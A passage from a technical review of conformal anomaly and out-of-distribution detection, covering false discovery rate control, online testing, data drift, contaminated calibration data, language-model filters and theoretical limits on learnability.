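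Randomised p-values remove the floor, and Deng and Fu prove that the FDR limit still holds if each input gets its own independent random number. But the random number can then determine whether an anomaly is flagged. An anomaly that scores below all 999 calibration inputs gets a randomised p-value drawn uniformly from between 0 and 0.001. If no other input stands out, the procedure flags it only when that value is at most 0.0001, which happens one time in ten.

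Deng and Fu show that giving the smallest random numbers to the most suspicious inputs can raise the FDR above the limit, because the numbers are then no longer independent of the scores. When no scores are tied, this changes which inputs the procedure flags but not how many.

### Results on real data

Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on seven public datasets, using Isolation Forest as the score. They took half of the normal examples for training and calibration, using at most 2,000 of them for calibration. For each split, they drew 100 test sets of up to 2,000 inputs, 10% of them anomalies. They applied the procedure with Storey's correction and an FDR limit of 20%.

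They compared ordinary p-values with calibration-conditional ones, which are made larger so that they are valid for the calibration set in hand with 90% probability. The table shows results for four of the seven datasets. For the fourth column, they averaged over the test sets for each split, then took the 90th percentile across splits.

| Dataset | P-values | Average share of flags that are wrong | 90th percentile | Anomalies caught |
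|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Ordinary | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% |
| Credit card | Conditional | 16.2% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | Ordinary | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% |
| Digits | Conditional | 5.2% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | Ordinary | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% |
| Shuttle | Conditional | 16.3% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| ALOI | Ordinary | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% |
| ALOI | Conditional | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary p-values kept the average near or below 20%, as the theory predicts, but one split in ten on the digits data had an average above 26.6%. Conditional p-values brought the 90th percentile to about 20% or less. They are larger than ordinary p-values, but on the shuttle data they detected almost as many anomalies because the score separates those anomalies so well.

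Conditional p-values reduced power by more than three-quarters on the digits data. The splitting rule leaves about 1,100 digits for calibration and 750 for each test set. With these sizes, the correction raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.0009 to 0.004, so the procedure must flag at least about 15 inputs or none at all. Without the correction, the minimum is three or four. This higher minimum probably explains part of the lost power.

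The ALOI results show that a detector can have a low FDR while catching essentially no anomalies. The detector's average share of wrong flags was low because it usually flagged nothing, and the share counts as zero when there are no flags.

Testing groups of inputs can recover power when anomalies arrive together. Bates and colleagues tested for anomalous batches by combining the p-values within each batch with Fisher's test. With ordinary p-values and an FDR limit of 10% on batches, the detector found 97% of the anomalous batches in the digits data and 60% in a mammography dataset. When it tested inputs individually, it found only 42% and 18% of the anomalies in these datasets, even with a looser limit of 20%. But someone still has to work out which inputs in a flagged batch are anomalous.

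### The share of wrong flags in the batch at hand

Because the FDR is an average over batches, it can hide large differences between them. A detector that flags nothing in 80% of batches and flags only normal inputs in the other 20% has an FDR of 20%, even though all its flags are wrong. In a batch without anomalies, every flag is wrong, so the FDR is the probability of flagging anything.

Users also need to set the limit before seeing the results. An analyst who gets too few flags at 5% may try 10%, then 15%, and report whichever level gives enough. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* simulates this on a drug-screening dataset, with an analyst who raises the level five percentage points at a time until the procedure selects at least 5% of the candidates. The true share of wrong selections was higher than the final level.

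As an alternative, the same work gives an upper limit on the actual share of wrong flags. With probability 1 − δ, this limit holds at every threshold at once, so an analyst can look at the whole curve of limits before choosing a threshold. It applies when the flagged inputs are all those scoring below some threshold, but not when a user picks them by hand.

The method relies on the fact that the p-values of normal inputs have a known joint distribution, which depends only on the number of calibration and test inputs. It has three steps:

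1. A computer draws random numbers in place of the scores, calculates their conformal p-values, and repeats this many times.
2. From these simulations, the method finds a curve that the share of p-values at or below each threshold stays under with probability 1 − δ.
3. For the real batch, the curve gives the largest plausible number of wrong flags at each threshold. Dividing by the number of flags gives the limit.

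Two refinements tighten the limit. The first uses the number of high p-values to cap how many inputs can be normal. The second uses the fact that each additional flag can add at most one wrong flag, so if at most 5 of the first 50 flags are wrong, at most 15 of the first 60 are.

In simulations with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 test inputs, a limit designed to hold 90% of the time held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. On the drug-screening data, it held in 92 of 100. The limit can be loose at any one threshold because it has to hold at all of them. Benjamini-Hochberg will therefore give more flags to a user who accepts a level fixed in advance and a guarantee that holds on average.

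### Decisions that can't wait for a batch

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values before it can flag anything. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) describes this problem in clinical trials. Researchers can calculate a patient's p-value when the patient arrives, but they would need a different rule to decide on enrolment immediately.

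Collecting inputs into hourly batches is a partial solution, but the FDR limit then applies to each hour separately. Suppose one hour in ten contains a single anomaly and the others contain none. At a 10% limit, the procedure raises at least one wrong flag in about one normal hour in ten. Ten hours therefore produce about one wrong flag and one anomaly, so about half of all flags are wrong even if the detector catches every anomaly.

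Online rules instead give each input its own level α_t as it arrives, and flag the input if its p-value is at most α_t. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, explain a standard rule called LORD++, which keeps

(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_t) / max(1, number of flags so far) ≤ α.

The levels for all inputs so far can add up to no more than a set maximum, which rises with each flag. With a 10% limit and no flags yet, that maximum is 0.1.

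Conformal p-values have a minimum, which makes this budget very tight. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value is below 0.001, so at most 100 levels can be large enough to flag anything. LORD++ doesn't raise its levels until it flags an input, so a detector that flags nothing among its first 100 inputs will never flag anything. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, the first anomaly will probably arrive after those 100 inputs.

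Another obstacle is that p-values may be dependent, and *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) notes that the LORD algorithm is known to control the FDR only for independent ones. It proposes an online version of Benjamini-Hochberg that works under positive dependence but may flag an input some time after it arrives. The method in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) also allows late flags but never withdraws one. Late flags could suit a fraud team that can reopen an old case, but not a system that has to stop a machine at once.

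Lu and colleagues remove much of the dependence by using feedback. After each decision, the system receives the input's true label and adds the input to the calibration set if it was normal. With randomised tie-breaking, the p-values of normal inputs are then independent. The system can also recover the budget it used on confirmed anomalies, since flagging them could not have been wrong.

They prove a limit on the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of wrong flags divided by the expected number of flags (counted as at least one). This is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the FDR itself, which has not yet been proved. The theorem also requires a correct label for every input immediately after the decision, including those the detector accepts. A hospital that checks flagged scans and only a sample of the others wouldn't meet this condition.

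Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, adjust the threshold directly, making it stricter after a wrong flag and looser after a right one. With a 10% target, a wrong flag moves the threshold nine times as far as a right one, so the adjustments cancel out when one flag in ten is wrong. They use only the labels of flagged inputs, which an operator who investigates every flag will already have.

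Their method bounds the actual share of wrong flags for any stream, even one that changes over time, though the bound approaches the target only as flags accumulate. In an example with 20 CIFAR-10 images, where cars and trucks were normal and cats were anomalies, it raised eight flags, one of them wrong, while LORD++ and two related rules raised none. Twenty images are too few to compare error rates, but the example shows how conservative the budget rules are at the start.

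Rules based on e-values can handle any dependence. An e-value measures evidence and averages at most 1 when an input is normal, so a large value suggests the input isn't normal. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) tested such rules on taxi demand in New York. An existing rule made 8 detections within periods that people had marked as anomalous, and two improved versions made 10 and 16. But these e-values came from a likelihood ratio, so they depend on a model of the data in a way that conformal p-values don't.

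### Which users need which promise

An FDR limit suits people who screen many inputs and spend time or money investigating each flag, such as a fraud team or a laboratory choosing candidates for further tests. It works best with large batches that contain a fair number of anomalies. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) simulates 200 regions of particle-physics data, ten of which contain a signal. Benjamini-Hochberg at a 10% limit shortlisted the signal regions. The paper treats the shortlist as a set of regions for follow-up rather than as evidence of a discovery, because an FDR limit allows some entries to be wrong.

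A limit on false alarms is better for the people being screened. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, an honest customer's chance of being flagged depends on how many fraudsters are in the same batch. In the Gaussian example, that chance is about 14 times as high when 20% of inputs are anomalous as when 2.5% are. A fixed false-alarm limit gives the customer the same protection in both cases. It also suits systems that judge one input at a time and operators who need to predict how many normal inputs will reach their staff.

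Choosing the threshold after seeing the results, or reporting how many flags in a particular batch could be wrong, requires the limits that hold at every threshold. For a stream, the choice depends mainly on whether feedback is available. If staff investigate every flag, the method of Humbert and colleagues is attractive because it corrects itself. Without feedback, the operator must accept cautious rules, delayed flags or a model of the data.

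None of these guarantees limits missed anomalies. A hospital that considers a missed disease much worse than an unnecessary check should be wary of an FDR limit, because the procedure becomes stricter about flagging cases as the disease becomes rarer. The hospital would do better to set the threshold from labelled anomalies and accept that most flags may be wrong.

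## What happens when the data change or the calibration set is contaminated

Limits on false alarms, misses and wrong flags all assume that new inputs resemble the data used to set the threshold. For a conformal threshold, new normal inputs must be exchangeable with the calibration inputs. For a threshold set from labelled anomalies, future anomalies must score like past ones. These assumptions can fail in four ways, which affect false alarms and misses differently.

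| What happens | Limit on false alarms, set from normal data | Limit on misses, set from labelled anomalies | Gaussian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data drift | Fails if normal scores fall | Holds | The normal mean falls from 5.5 to 3.5, and false alarms at −1.08 rise from 5% to 13% |
| The mix of normal classes changes | Fails if low-scoring classes become more common | Holds | A class averaging 3.5 grows from half to 90% of normal inputs, while the rest average 7.5, and false alarms rise from 5% to 8% |
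| The anomalies change | Holds | Fails if anomalies score higher | The OOD mean rises from −6 to −5, and misses at 0.58 rise from 5% to 8% |
| Anomalies enter the calibration set | Usually holds, with fewer false alarms than intended | Unaffected | 5% of the calibration set is anomalous, and misses rise from 11% to 25% |

A limit on the share of wrong flags relies on the same p-values as a limit on false alarms, so it can fail in the same cases.

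### When normal data drift

A two-point fall in normal scores raises false alarms but leaves misses at 11%, because the anomalies' scores haven't changed. If experts' labels set the threshold instead, the drift raises the share of normal inputs that the experts have to check from 11% to 23% at the threshold of 0.58.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of email filters built on language models, shows that the false-alarm rate in this case is at most α + ε. Here ε is the total variation distance between the old and new normal data, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. For the two-point drift, ε is 0.20, so the bound is 25%, about twice the actual rate of 13%. A developer can rarely estimate ε without new normal data, and could use that data to recalibrate instead.

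The share of flagged inputs isn't a reliable sign of the drift either, because it also rises when anomalies become more common. With 20% of inputs OOD, the drift raises the share from 22% to 28%. It would rise just as much if normal inputs stayed the same and anomalies grew from 20% to 27% of the stream. Someone has to check some of the flagged inputs to tell which has happened.

### Weighting the calibration data

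When data drift gradually, a developer can give more weight to the calibration inputs that most resemble current ones. The weighted p-value is

p(x) = (1 + total weight of calibration inputs scoring at or below s(x)) / (1 + total weight of all calibration inputs),

where each weight wᵢ is between 0 and 1. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 that the false-alarm rate is then at most

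α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new input swapped places with calibration input i. It is zero if the scores are exchangeable, so the weights should be low where dᵢ is high.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 normal inputs from before the two-point drift and 100 from after it. With equal weights, a 5% threshold flags about 11.3% of new normal inputs. Giving each old input a weight of 0.1 reduces this to about 7.4%. Lower weights also make the p-values coarser, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + Σ wᵢ).

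*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) learns the weights from the data. Its score is the error of a pretrained forecasting model, with the sign reversed to match the convention here. P-values of normal inputs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so after every ten observations the method adjusts the weights to make the spread of recent p-values more even. If the signal repeats, the method can learn to give more weight to errors from the same part of earlier cycles. The total weight must stay above 99 so that p-values can fall to about 1%.

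The theory covers this method only partly. The bound treats the weights as fixed, but the method learns them from past scores. The method also makes 15 forecasts of each value, from one to 15 steps ahead, and takes the median of the 15 p-values. The median is α or less when at least eight of the p-values are, which could happen with probability up to 15α/8 even if each p-value were valid.

Martinez Gil and colleagues tested the method on seven collections of time series with three forecasting models. They measured calibration error, which reflects how far the actual false-alarm rate is from the intended one. It averaged 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points with learned weights, 3.8 to 4.4 with an ordinary conformal threshold, and 7.5 to 9.0 with a Gaussian one. The results varied a lot between collections, but the three approaches ranked in the same order for all three forecasting models.

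The method also adapts to lasting faults. When a signal enters an anomalous state and stays there, the method adds the new errors to the past scores, and the alarms soon stop. Martinez Gil and colleagues see this as a way to avoid repeated alarms, and it suits an operator who only needs to know that something has changed. But it would be dangerous for the operator to assume that the fault had gone because the alarms had stopped.

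### When the mix of normal classes changes

A single threshold can flag images from some normal classes much more often than others. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measured this using a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images overall. With the classifier's largest raw output as the score, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.5% to 8.8% across classes. If only the mix of classes changes, the overall rate must stay within that range. On 43 types of German traffic sign, with a nearest-neighbour score, the detector flagged 67.5% of the normal images in one class. It would raise many false alarms on a road with many signs of that type.

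Their solution was to set a separate threshold for each class. The detector compares an input's score with the threshold for the class that the classifier predicts. This usually had a small effect on misses. With the largest raw output as the score, misses rose from 39% to 42% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 73% to 71% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, they rose from 57% to 65%.

Guarrera and colleagues report that the class-wise thresholds accepted between 94.9% and 95.0% of images in every CIFAR-10 class. These rates are too similar to come from a test on new data. With 1,000 images per class, chance alone would give them a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, but the reported rates have a standard deviation of 0.03. The researchers probably set and tested the thresholds on the same images.

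Using the predicted class is also sensitive to changes in how common each class is, because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 5% of dogs as cats. If dogs and cats are equally common, about 5% of the images it labels as cats are really dogs. If dogs become nine times as common as cats, that share rises to 31%. Misclassified images tend to get low scores, so false alarms among images labelled as cats would rise even though neither animal looks any different.

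Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes may not have enough data for their own thresholds. A conformal version of these per-class thresholds at a 5% level needs at least 19 calibration inputs per class, or 19,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### When the anomalies change

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested a change in anomalies by raising the mean OOD score from −6 to −5 halfway through a stream of 100,000 inputs. This raises the threshold that keeps misses at 5% from 0.58 to 1.58. Their basic method is slow to find the new threshold because it estimates the miss rate from every anomaly that experts have found so far. If one input in five is OOD, about 10,000 anomalies arrive before the change. After 1,000 more, the old threshold misses about 8% of current anomalies, but the estimated miss rate across all 11,000 is only 5.3%.

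A sliding window speeds this up by using only the most recent anomalies. With a window of 5,000, the estimate at the same point would be 5.6%, and the old anomalies would be gone after about 25,000 inputs. But a small window limits how narrow the margin for sampling error can get. With the constants from the experiments, the margin is at least 1.4 percentage points for a window of 5,000 and 1.0 for 10,000, so the target miss rate has to be about 3.6% or 4.0% instead of 5%. In the original Gaussian example, the detector would then accept about 86% or 87% of normal inputs instead of 89%.

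The system can also check for a change directly, declaring one when the estimated miss rate minus the margin is above the limit. In one version, it then empties the window and sends every input to an expert, which stops misses at once. The experts have to repeat the start-up labelling, which takes about 1,800 inputs when one in five is OOD.

With smaller windows, the method detected the change sooner and brought misses back under 5% faster, both in the simulation and on images. In the tests with restarts, the threshold never came close to the best one with a window of 5,000, and having no window delayed detection. Vishwakarma and colleagues considered 10,000 a good compromise. That choice depends on the length of their experiment, since a window of 10,000 still held nearly all the anomalies found before the change. In a hospital where anomalies are rare, a window that size might take years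 to fill.

Yamada and colleagues ran similar tests with ASAT, which retrains the score as well as moving the threshold. They changed the OOD images after 50,000 inputs and repeated each test five times. The miss rate rose above the 5% limit for a while when the anomalies changed from digits and textures to photographs that look more like CIFAR-10, but it stayed below the limit when the change went the other way.

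In a test where the anomalies changed from scene photographs to CIFAR-100 images, ASAT had larger temporary violations than the fixed-score method because its score had specialised in recognising the old anomalies. ASAT soon brought misses back below 5%, and it accepted more normal images than the fixed-score method both before and after the change. Smaller windows again gave faster recovery but kept the detector further from its best performance.

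The true violations were probably larger than the reported ones. Yamada and colleagues calculated the miss rate over the last 50,000 inputs, which they describe as a more optimistic measure. 5,000 inputs after the change, 90% of the inputs in that window still came from before it. If the detector had missed 4% of the old anomalies and 14% of the new ones, the measured rate would be 5%.

Neither method has a guarantee when the anomalies change. Yamada and colleagues suggest restarting after each detected change, so that the original guarantee applies to each stable period. Even then, no guarantee would limit how many anomalies are missed between a change and its detection.

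### When anomalies enter the calibration set

Calibration data often come from a system's own records, which may contain unnoticed anomalies. Suppose five of 99 calibration inputs are obvious anomalies that score below all the normal ones. A 5% conformal threshold is the fifth lowest score, which is the highest score among these anomalies. The detector then misses any less obvious anomaly that scores above this threshold.

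The table shows the effect in the Gaussian example with a large calibration set.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Anomalies in the calibration set | Threshold | Actual false-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | −1.08 | 5% | 11% |
| 5% | 1% | −1.43 | 4.2% | 13% |
| 5% | 5% | −3.36 | 1.3% | 25% |
| 1% | None | −3.81 | 1% | 29% |
| 1% | 1% | −5.07 | 0.4% | 41% |
| 1% | 5% | −9.40 | 0.01% | 80% |

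The damage is greatest when anomalies make up a larger share of the calibration set than the intended false-alarm rate, because they can then fill most of the low ranks that determine the threshold.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, 2025) prove that false alarms stay within the limit as long as the anomalies hidden in the reference data are more likely than normal inputs to score below the threshold. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* describes this as failing safe, but lists exceptions, such as anomalies that look more normal than the normal data.

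Anomalies in the calibration set that score high, as normal inputs do, raise the false-alarm rate only slightly. If 50 of 999 calibration inputs are anomalies and all of them score high, the 5% threshold is the 50th lowest score among the 949 normal inputs. The false-alarm rate is then 50/950, or 5.3%, which is the most that 50 anomalies can raise it. Extra misses are the greater danger, and a check on false alarms would not reveal them.

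### Cleaning the calibration set

Deleting the lowest-scoring calibration inputs to remove anomalies also removes unusual normal inputs. The remaining inputs vary less than normal data do, so the threshold ends up too high. In the Gaussian example with 5% contamination, deleting the lowest 5% of scores would raise the false-alarm rate from the intended 1% to about 2.1%.

Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check the lowest-scoring inputs and delete only confirmed anomalies, so even unusual normal inputs stay. They tested this on six image collections, with CIFAR-10 as normal data, a 1% limit on false alarms and 50 checks.

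| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarms, 1% contamination | False alarms, 3% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Anomalies caught at 5% contamination, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the lowest scores unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Check the 50 lowest scores | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Remove every anomaly (ideal) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |

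Checking 50 inputs nearly doubled the number of anomalies caught at 5% contamination and kept false alarms within the limit. Checking 50 random inputs and calibrating only on the normal ones caught no anomalies, because a 1% level needs at least 99 calibration inputs.

The proof shows that the false alarm rate exceeds the limit α by at most about 1/(n₀ + 1), where n₀ is the number of normal calibration inputs. This holds if the remaining anomalies still tend to score low and the number of checks is at most α(n + 1), where n is the total number of calibration inputs. At a 1% limit, 50 checks therefore require at least 4,999 calibration inputs. On tabular data, the false alarm rate stayed within the limit even with more checks than the proof allows.

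Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, explains when deleting suspicious inputs without checking them can work. Wang studies prediction sets, but the argument also applies to OOD thresholds. If a share ε of the calibration set is anomalous, and the filter keeps a share p_c of normal inputs and p_d of anomalies, the anomalous share afterwards is

εp_d / ((1 − ε)p_c + εp_d).

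If 5% of the calibration set is anomalous, a filter that keeps 98% of normal inputs and 20% of anomalies reduces that share to about 1%. The share stays at 5% if the filter keeps both at the same rate. Among normal inputs, the filter should also be unrelated to the detector's score, or it will distort the normal scores that set the threshold. Deleting the inputs with the lowest scores distorts them badly because it filters on the detector's score itself.

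Deleting calibration inputs without checking them can also weaken the guarantee. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a traffic system that deletes the most unusual 2% of its calibration scores and assumes that at most 2% are anomalous. Its upper bound on the false-alarm rate is four percentage points above the intended rate, or 9% when the intended rate is 5%. Without deletion, 2% contamination could raise that 5% rate to only about 5.1%.

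### Testing data from an outside source

A hospital with few normal scans might get more from other hospitals, but those scans may include other diseases or come from different machines. Vejling and colleagues developed tests of whether a supplier's data are contaminated beyond a chosen limit. The buyer takes a small sample of the supplier's data and calculates a conformal p-value for each input, using its own normal data for calibration. Anomalies tend to have low p-values, so one version of the test counts the p-values above a cut-off and rejects the supplier if the count is too low to be consistent with the limit.

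In the experiments, the buyer had 40 calibration images and received 40 from each supplier, with a cut-off of 5/41. If all 40 of a supplier's images were normal, about 35 would have p-values above the cut-off. If anomalies always have low p-values, about 32 would at 10% contamination and about 25 at 30%. The test calculates how likely a count as low as the observed one would be at the highest contamination the buyer accepts. This calculation is valid for small samples and any score.

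Vejling and colleagues simulated ten suppliers of retinal images, with contamination from 0% to 100%. They allowed an average of up to 10% of the rejected suppliers to be acceptable. The counting test rejected 91% of unacceptable suppliers when the buyer tolerated no contamination, 81% at a tolerance of 10%, and 70% at 20%. In a harder simulation, where every acceptable supplier was exactly at the tolerance, wrong rejections made up 10.6%, 7.1% and 4.9% of all rejections at those three tolerances.

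The guarantee protects good suppliers from rejection, but it doesn't show that an accepted supplier's data are clean, because a small sample may contain too little evidence to reject a bad supplier. A buyer who wants to use the data for calibration should still check the lowest-scoring inputs by hand.

### Language models and changed prompts

The same problems arise with thresholds on the inputs or answers of language models. Bista and colleagues calibrated email filters on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a 1% limit on false alarms. The scores came from BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, and from two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. On test emails from the same sources, the false-alarm rates were 0.6% for BERT, 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.1% for GPT-4o.

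Bista and colleagues caution that these results don't show the limit would hold for legitimate emails from other sources. If a company receives 50,000 emails a day, nearly all legitimate, even a small excess, such as a false-alarm rate of 1.5% instead of 1%, would mean about 750 false alarms a day instead of 500.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, put the threshold on answers instead. Their models answer a multiple-choice question only if they give the chosen option a high enough probability. The threshold, calibrated on questions with known answers, should keep errors to 10% of the answers given. The guarantee doesn't carry over when the prompts change, but Salem and colleagues found that recalibrating for the new prompts could restore it. Developers control the fixed instructions around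 each question, so they can recalibrate before changing them, but they can't recalibrate in advance for changes in what users ask.

When the mix of questions changed, errors under a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Salem and colleagues instead set separate thresholds for groups of questions, similar to class-wise thresholds for images. On one benchmark, two of the three models then had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models answered no questions at all.

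Changing the model can matter as much as changing the prompt. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests filters that remove doubtful claims from a model's answers. Filters calibrated on claims from GPT-4 did not reliably keep their guarantee on claims from an open-source model. With some scores the filters kept the guarantee, but they removed many more correct claims.

Weighting can help here, as it does with time series. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. When the subject changed on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, its prediction sets contained the right answer more reliably than ordinary conformal sets did. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) applies a related method to detecting false statements by language models. This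 method and an ordinary conformal threshold both caught roughly the intended share of false statements on average, but the ordinary threshold's results varied more as the mix of topics changed.

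## How much a threshold can do for a weak score

Recalibration can restore an error limit after the data change, but it can't separate normal and anomalous scores that overlap. In the ALOI tests by Bates and colleagues, for instance, the detector stayed within its error limit but caught no anomalies.

### An upper limit for every rule

Every detector flags some set F of inputs, however the developer chose its threshold. Its power is the probability of F under the OOD distribution, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of F under the normal distribution. Therefore

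power − false-alarm rate = P_out(F) − P_in(F) ≤ TV,

because TV, the total variation distance, is the largest such difference for any set of inputs.

In the Gaussian example, TV is 0.85, so no rule with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch more than 90% of anomalies. The usual threshold already catches 89%. If OOD scores averaged 0 instead of −6, TV would be 0.51 and the bound would be 56%. The best possible rule would catch only 39%, because the bound is exact at only one false-alarm rate, which isn't 5% here.

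A wrapper uses only the scores, so it is limited by the distance between the two score distributions. This distance is never larger than the distance between the two input distributions, and it can be much smaller. For random scores it is zero, so the power equals the false-alarm rate at any threshold.

### Anomalies inside the accepted region

A large total variation (TV) distance between normal and anomalous data doesn't ensure that a detector built from normal data will find the anomalies. Suppose normal readings from a sensor vary continuously between 0 and 100, and a broken sensor always returns exactly 50. The TV distance is 1, because a rule that flags only the value 50 makes no errors. But a developer who has seen only normal readings has no reason to exclude 50. If the detector accepts the middle of the range, it misses every anomaly, and collecting more normal readings would not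 help.

A very cautious detector could avoid this. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) studies learning from examples of one class, here the normal inputs. The developer starts with a class of possible normal regions and accepts an input only if every region in the class that contains the whole sample also contains that input. If the true region belongs to the class, this rule never misses an anomaly.

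The cautious rule causes false alarms. If the developer knows only that the normal region is convex (without dents or holes), the rule accepts the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex shape that contains it. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes a case where 99% of normal inputs lie on the edge of a circle and 1% lie inside it. The hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, so the detector flags at least 99% of new normal inputs.

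The title result of Ben-David and colleagues concerns procedures that must return a region from the original class without using randomness. For one class, it is impossible to prove or disprove from the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) that such a procedure exists. This matters little in practice, because a randomised procedure exists for that class, and the question has a definite answer whenever the possible inputs are countable, as digital data are.

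### The best score depends on the anomalies

The likelihood-ratio rule, which requires knowing both distributions, flags x when p_out(x) > t × p_in(x), with t chosen so that the false-alarm rate is exactly α. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule with a false-alarm rate of at most α has higher power.

To prove it, let g*(x) be 1 where the likelihood-ratio rule flags x and 0 elsewhere, and define g(x) in the same way for a competing rule. For every x,

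(g*(x) − g(x)) × (p_out(x) − t × p_in(x)) ≥ 0,

because g* is 1 exactly where the second factor is positive. Adding this up over all inputs shows that the likelihood-ratio rule's advantage in power is at least t times the difference between α and the competitor's false-alarm rate, which is never negative. With t = 1, the rule also reaches the total variation bound.

The ratio contains p_out, so the best score generally depends on the kind of anomaly. The loss from not knowing p_out can be large. Suppose normal inputs have independent standard Gaussian features, and anomalies are shifted by 2.875 standard deviations, as in the running example. The best score is the position along the direction of the shift if the developer knows that direction, and the distance from the normal mean if every direction is equally likely.

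| What the developer knows | Anomalies caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| The direction of the shift | 89% |
| One feature shifts, up or down | 82% |
| The shift is somewhere among 10 features | 45% |
| The shift is somewhere among 100 features | 15% |

The anomalies are equally far from normal in every row, and each threshold gives exactly 5% false alarms.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with real images. Their benchmark contains 655 pictures from the ImageNet validation set that, on close inspection, show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, labelled as an electric ray. They tested SigLIP2-g, a network that matches images with text, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. The best score using only the names of the normal classes caught 28% of the anomalies.

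Another score compares an image with a list of names, some for normal classes and some for other things, and measures what share of the similarity falls on the normal classes. It caught 49% of anomalies when the other names were about 19,600 plausible lookalikes written by a language model, and 94% when they were the true names of the anomalies. Nobody would have the true names in practice, but the result shows that the network's features already contained the necessary information.

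Which names worked better depended on the anomalies. Using the lookalike names, eight networks missed an average of 59% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures and 40% of a set of plant photographs. Using names chosen from a general dictionary to be unlike the normal classes, they missed 75% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures but only 1% of the plants.

### What normal data can teach

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a procedure trained only on normal data can learn to detect OOD inputs. It defines detection as learnable if the trained detector's expected loss approaches that of the best detector in a chosen class as the normal sample grows. The same guaranteed convergence rate must hold for every pair of normal and OOD distributions under consideration, and for every share of OOD inputs.

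They prove two main impossibility results:

- If any pair of distributions is possible, detection is not learnable for any class that contains at least two detectors that disagree about what to flag.
- If the two distributions never overlap, detection is still not learnable when the class has finite VC dimension, every input is flagged by at least one detector in the class, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept.

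The VC dimension of a class of detectors is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. It is finite for most neural networks of a fixed size. Similar results hold when AUROC replaces the loss.

The definition of learnability is so strict that even the Gaussian example fails it, because the best threshold depends on the share of OOD inputs, which can't be determined from normal data. Yet in that example, a detector with 5% false alarms catches 89% of anomalies. "Not learnable" here means that no procedure can always come close to the best detector, but a detector can still be useful in a particular case.

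Garov and Chaudhuri drop the restriction on the class of detectors and consider two kinds of learning. In uniform learning, the developer can state in advance how many normal inputs are enough for a given accuracy. In non-uniform learning, some finite number is enough, but it depends on the unknown distributions.

Their no-free-lunch theorem rules out uniform learning when the possible pairs of normal and OOD regions have infinite VC dimension, in a version adapted to such pairs, and the inputs can have any distribution within those regions.

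If the developer knows only that the regions don't overlap, even non-uniform learning is impossible. Every procedure has an expected error rate of at least π(1 − π) in some case, where π is the share of OOD inputs. With π = 20%, this bound is 16%, only 4 percentage points below the error rate from accepting everything. The proof uses detectors that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one, much like the broken sensor. This class has a VC dimension of 1, so the proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that finite VC dimension is enough if the class contains a perfect detector.

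#### Settings that escape

The positive results all restrict where anomalies can be or how the data are spread:

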